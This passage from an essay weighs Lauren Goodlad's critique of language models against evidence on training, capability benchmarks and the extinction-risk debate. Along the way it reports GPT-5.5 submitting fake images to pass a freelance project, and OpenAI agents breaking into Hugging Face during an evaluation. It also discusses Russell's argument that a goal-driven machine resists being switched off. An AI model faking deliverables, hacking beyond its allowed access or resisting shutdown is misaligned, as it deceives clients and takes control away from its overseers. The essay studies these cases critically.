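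OpenAI's research shows how much such work can matter. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's attempts, then trained it further on this material. People preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Sometimes the improvement is partly cosmetic, as Goodlad suspects. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that LLMs attach extremely negative stereotypes to speakers of African American English. Training on human feedback had made the models' explicit statements about Black people more favourable but had not removed this hidden prejudice.

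The harder test of her argument is a training method that doesn't need people to rate the answers, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in its January 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1. The researchers gave a model mathematics and programming problems and had it write several answers to each. Software compared the final answers with known solutions, or ran the code against tests. Training then adjusted the model's weights to make the better answers in each batch more likely. In the first version, R1-Zero, no person rated or corrected anything at this stage, yet the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

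People still wrote the text on which the model first trained, as well as many of the problems and solutions. R1-Zero's working was also hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek had human annotators tidy some examples before it trained the version it released for general use. Their corrections made the model's working easier to read, but it was automatic checking that made the model better at mathematics. Goodlad's account of "reasoning" models leaves out the training that made comparing answers useful. Her argument about data workers remains sound as a complaint about hidden labour, but it is out of date as an explanation of what the best models can do in mathematics and programming.

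### The record on capability

Whether a model understands language is a separate question from what work it can do. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2026) argues that disputes over stochastic parrots conflate several kinds of meaning and agency. For example, he distinguishes between representing something by drawing the right inferences about it and representing it by tracking it in the environment. If understanding requires a desire to say something, as Goodlad thinks, no test score will count against her view. But evidence of what models can do does bear on her remarks about workers. In August 2026 she told University of California Press that running the models often costs considerably more than employing the people they are supposed to replace, and that the models "rarely can replace" those people, however large the budget.

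The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 was poor evidence that progress had slowed, though many people shared Goodlad's disappointment with it. METR measured the model's time horizon at release as a little over two hours, which was in line with the trend.

The Remote Labor Index is a more direct test of her claim about workers. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the index has 240 projects, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of projects at launch, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent by July 2026. In November, according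 to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model scored 41.3 per cent.

"Rarely" was therefore a fair description of these results when Goodlad gave her interview, and her point about cost was plausible too. The projects were worth about $600 each on average, and the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per attempt. Since about one attempt in six succeeded, an acceptable result could cost more than $900. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget per attempt would reduce that to about $360. The client would still have to check which attempts had succeeded, and AI is not much help with that yet. The AI judges that the organisers tried overrated GPT-5.5's work by a factor of nearly three. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a judge could detect this only by opening the model itself.

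Doing a job also takes more than completing a project. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work. These results support Goodlad's doubts about replacing workers, at least in research, but not the idea that no amount of spending could change this, given how quickly the freelance scores rose.

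The stochastic-parrots description of a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of old text poorly fits two recent results in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Anthropic reports that its new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means putting it into a language that software can check.

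Bender and colleagues could answer that they always allowed for success at tasks where manipulating form is enough, and that formal proof is as pure an example as any. That would protect their claim about meaning, but unless they can specify in advance which tasks require more than form, the claim can't be used to predict what the next model will be unable to do.

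## The extinction warnings of 2023 and the charge of distraction

Goodlad attacks predictions of AGI in her essay on active language but doesn't mention human extinction there. Nor does she discuss it in her long 2026 interview with University of California Press. The distraction argument, that focusing on extinction risk takes attention and political effort away from present harms, comes from her allies, above all Bender, Gebru and Hanna.

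Goodlad came closest to the charge of distraction in February 2023, a month before the first big warning. In *Now the Humanities Can Disrupt "AI"*, she and Baker noted that both "those who gush over 'AI'" and "those who fear it" compare machines with human minds. This groups enthusiasts with worriers, as Bender and Hanna later did, but it criticizes the comparison and doesn't address the chance of a catastrophe. That July, when extinction was widely in the news, Goodlad advised librarians not to panic and described AI as a "political economy that concentrates power".

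Goodlad is alarmed by the people in charge of AI. She told University of California Press that the most vocal tech oligarchs are "outright authoritarians" who want to buy elections, prevent regulation, control the media and dominate the world economy. Anyone who believes that has a serious reason to worry about AI's owners before worrying about the technology itself.

The teaching guide from Critical AI @ Rutgers comes a little closer to the distraction argument. Its reading list includes an August 2023 *Scientific American* article by Bender and Hanna whose headline contrasts "real harm" with "End-of-Humanity Hype". But the list is weak evidence of what its compilers believe, especially since there are many of them.

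### The pause letter, the reply and the one-sentence statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), mixes near and distant worries. The signers asked whether machines should flood the news with propaganda and take over even fulfilling jobs. They also asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation.

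The open letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could be very dangerous. "Stochastic Parrots" was a strange source for this claim, since it had argued that language models don't understand anything. Gebru and her three co-authors replied on 31 March, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, and pointed out that they had proposed them in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds overshadowed these proposals, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's institute, DAIR, says that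 the harms are "real and present", that they follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploited labour.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't ..." Bender wrote on Twitter that she was glad to see the question about propaganda, but called the questions after it "unhinged" hype, "helping those building this stuff sell it".

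The second warning came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible.

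Bender and Hanna's *Scientific American* article was partly an answer to this sentence. They wrote that the real threat from AI was wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. In *The AI Con*, they argue that AI's boosters and its "doomers" both think AI is about to become enormously powerful and disagree only about whether it will save people or kill them. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI's existential threat in 2026, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) described it as part of his "descent into doomerism".

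The charge of distraction combines three claims: that extinction warnings are marketing, that they displace attention from present harms, and that the danger is unfounded. Any of these could be true without the others. For instance, a sincere warning can still draw attention away from present harms, and the danger could be real even if a company warns of it to promote its products.

### Are the warnings marketing?

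There were good reasons to be suspicious of the warnings. Altman and Hassabis run companies that sell AI, and saying that AI might end the world makes their products sound powerful. Elon Musk signed the pause letter about two weeks after incorporating his own AI company, xAI. His foundation had given the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, according to *PC Gamer*. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that governments should consider licensing powerful models. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its planned AI law.

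But most of the people who signed the May statement were not selling anything. Hinton had left Google that month so he could speak freely. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Statement on AI Extinction* welcomed the signatures of the philosopher David Chalmers, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. The worry is also much older than the companies. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines.

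The pause letter is also hard to explain as advertising, since it asked AI developers to stop work. Goodlad's own analysis suggests another reason to distinguish its signers from the boosters. She rejects the idea that AI is inevitable, and anyone who calls for a pause must reject it too. According to Daily Nous, the signers wrote that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Goodlad made a similar complaint three years later, when she told University of California Press that tech leaders and their investors may believe they alone decide what counts as progress.

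More recent evidence comes from inside the companies. On 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some wanted training to stop. Marketing doesn't explain this very well, because a company can't sell customers a model it is afraid to release. It might explain a little, since many of these employees own shares and rumours of a terrifying secret model may impress investors. Still, the simplest explanation is that the employees who told a reporter they were frightened of the models meant it.

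### What happened to California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from AI that offered a practical test of the marketing claim. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and submit to outside audits. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement.

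OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting some of them, said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The head of OpenAI had signed a sentence about extinction, which had no legal force, but a year later his company fought a bill intended to make such a disaster less likely. This makes OpenAI look less sincere, but it also weakens the theory that extinction talk serves the industry. If companies wanted people to fear catastrophe because it was good for business, they might have been expected to welcome the bill or at least put up with it.

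Critical AI @ Rutgers supported SB 1047. Its teaching guide quotes the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, who called the bill "modest" and said that its defeat would demonstrate the power of money in American politics. The group discusses the bill under concentration of power, as an example of corporate lobbying, and doesn't mention that its purpose was to prevent catastrophes. This is consistent, since one can object to the lobbying without sharing the fears of the bill's supporters. But supporting the bill put Goodlad's group on the same side as Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had signed a letter with Lessig endorsing it.

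The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He said a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. In September 2025 he signed a weaker successor, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish how they plan to manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require audits or a means of shutting models down.

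### Do the warnings displace present harms?

Torben Swoboda and colleagues examined the distraction argument in a 2025 paper on popular objections to the idea of existential risk from AI. They note that critics mostly make these objections in the media and that academics have seldom analysed them rigorously. The distraction argument needs a further premise before anyone can assess it. Talk of extinction uses up attention, but so does every cause, including the campaign against biased hiring software. To show that people should talk less about extinction, critics must also show that present harms deserve the attention more. That depends partly on how likely extinction is, so critics can't use the distraction argument to avoid that question.

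The claim that the warnings displace other concerns can be tested. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search for a convenient result afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their worries. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, the participants came from the United States and Britain.

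People worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it, but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

People who take the risk of extinction seriously welcomed this result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cited it in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, though he disliked Hoes's phrase for his own worry, "sci-fi doom". By "complements" he means that people who start to worry about one danger from AI tend to become more receptive to concerns about others. Erich Grunewald had reached a similar conclusion in a 2023 post, *Attention on existential risk from AI*, drawing on evidence such as recent policy, internet searches and the funding of groups that work on present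 harms.

Extinction warnings may not even hold people's attention long enough to displace anything else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested different messages on the public and argued that extinction is a poor way to mobilise people, because they avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern more. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy recalled in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that more than 30,000 people had signed the pause letter, and that the public then moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

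However, survey experiments leave out the people the distraction argument is mostly about. Survey respondents can worry about two things at once, but legislatures have limited time for debate, ministries have limited budgets, and newspapers have limited space on the front page. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions soon after people read a few headlines, so their results can't show the effect of several years of summits and lobbying. Bareis and Ackerl, who study the politics of technology, argue that the story of catastrophic AI is already influencing policy and committing governments to particular choices. They cite Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who quoted the extinction statement in her annual address in September 2023.

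The AI Act that European legislators passed in 2024 doesn't fit the argument well, because it is mainly about present harms. It restricts facial recognition by the police, bans social scoring and sets rules for software that marks exams or selects job applicants. Its rules on the "systemic risk" of the largest models are a smaller part. Similarly, in the month that Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he signed 17 other bills on generative AI. These included two measures that Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had wanted, one requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and the other requiring large providers to label synthetic media.

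Events in Britain support the distraction argument better. The government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and set up an AI Safety Institute to study the risks of advanced models. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An official body founded amid the extinction warnings had therefore set aside one of the harms that Goodlad and her allies care about. But ministers cited national security and crime as their reasons, and they might have neglected bias just as much without any talk of extinction.

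None of these cases can show what would have happened if nobody had warned about extinction. But the critics claimed that the warnings caused distraction, and after three years there is little evidence that they did. Sanders, the legislator whose "doomerism" disappointed Bender and Hanna, had spent the previous autumn warning about job losses and calling for a halt to new data centres.

### Is the danger unfounded?

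El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, criticises two of the bleakest works of that year: *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both depend on a chain of events in which an AI that is good at AI research improves itself, the improved version does so faster, and the process ends in a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. Its goals differ from what people want, and it is too powerful to correct. El Louadi finds no sign of these steps in the record up to late 2025, and concludes that the story mainly distracts from the growing power of technology companies.

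This is a fair reply to anyone who is nearly certain of disaster, but it is much less effective against someone who puts the chance at one in twenty. That was the median answer when Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. The figure is uncertain, because most of the researchers they contacted didn't reply and the answers depended on the wording of the question. Nobody knows how to measure such a probability, but the risk could be higher or lower than the survey suggests, and the uncertainty doesn't justify treating it as zero.

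The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it has to be before one can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". People apply this rule to aircraft and nuclear reactors without calling it hype. The rule should cover a danger only if it has at least a plausible mechanism, since one can endlessly invent terrible but wildly improbable disasters.

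Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the pause letter, has proposed one. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that a machine pursuing a badly chosen goal will resist interference, even without hatred or a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. Even a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on. A small mistake in a machine's goal can do more harm as the machine becomes more capable.

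If Russell is right, the stochastic-parrots argument doesn't reduce the danger very much, even if LLMs have no understanding and no desire to say anything, as Goodlad argues. Russell is concerned with whether a system can choose actions that bring about some result, and whether people want that result. A chess program has no desire to win in Goodlad's sense, but it can still capture its opponent's queen. Her view would count against the danger if a lack of understanding firmly limited what the systems could do, but what they have done so far gives little sign of such a limit.

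Russell's argument also doesn't require AGI to be close. He says that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would call it too soon to worry, because the right time to start depends on how long it takes to prepare. Critics can fairly answer that astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, while no one can calculate when or whether AGI will arrive. That uncertainty makes planning harder, but it doesn't show there is plenty of time. So even if Goodlad is right that companies exaggerate how soon AGI will come, there could still be good reason to work on the danger now.

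The distraction argument has usually assumed a clear line between real, present harms and unreal, speculative ones. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Mitchell was working at Hugging Face when she told Reuters that she didn't have the privilege of ignoring active harms.

DAIR's 2023 summary covers the break-in well enough, since a corporation chose to run the agents and failed to contain them. But the signers of the pause letter feared that capable systems would do damage their operators had not intended, and the break-in is also a small example of that. Critical AI @ Rutgers already counts the hacking of cars and other automated systems as a serious potential harm, but it classes this as malicious use, and the July 2026 break-in involved no malicious user. Human extinction remains speculative,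 and a break-in is far less severe, but small-scale loss of control now belongs on any list of present harms.
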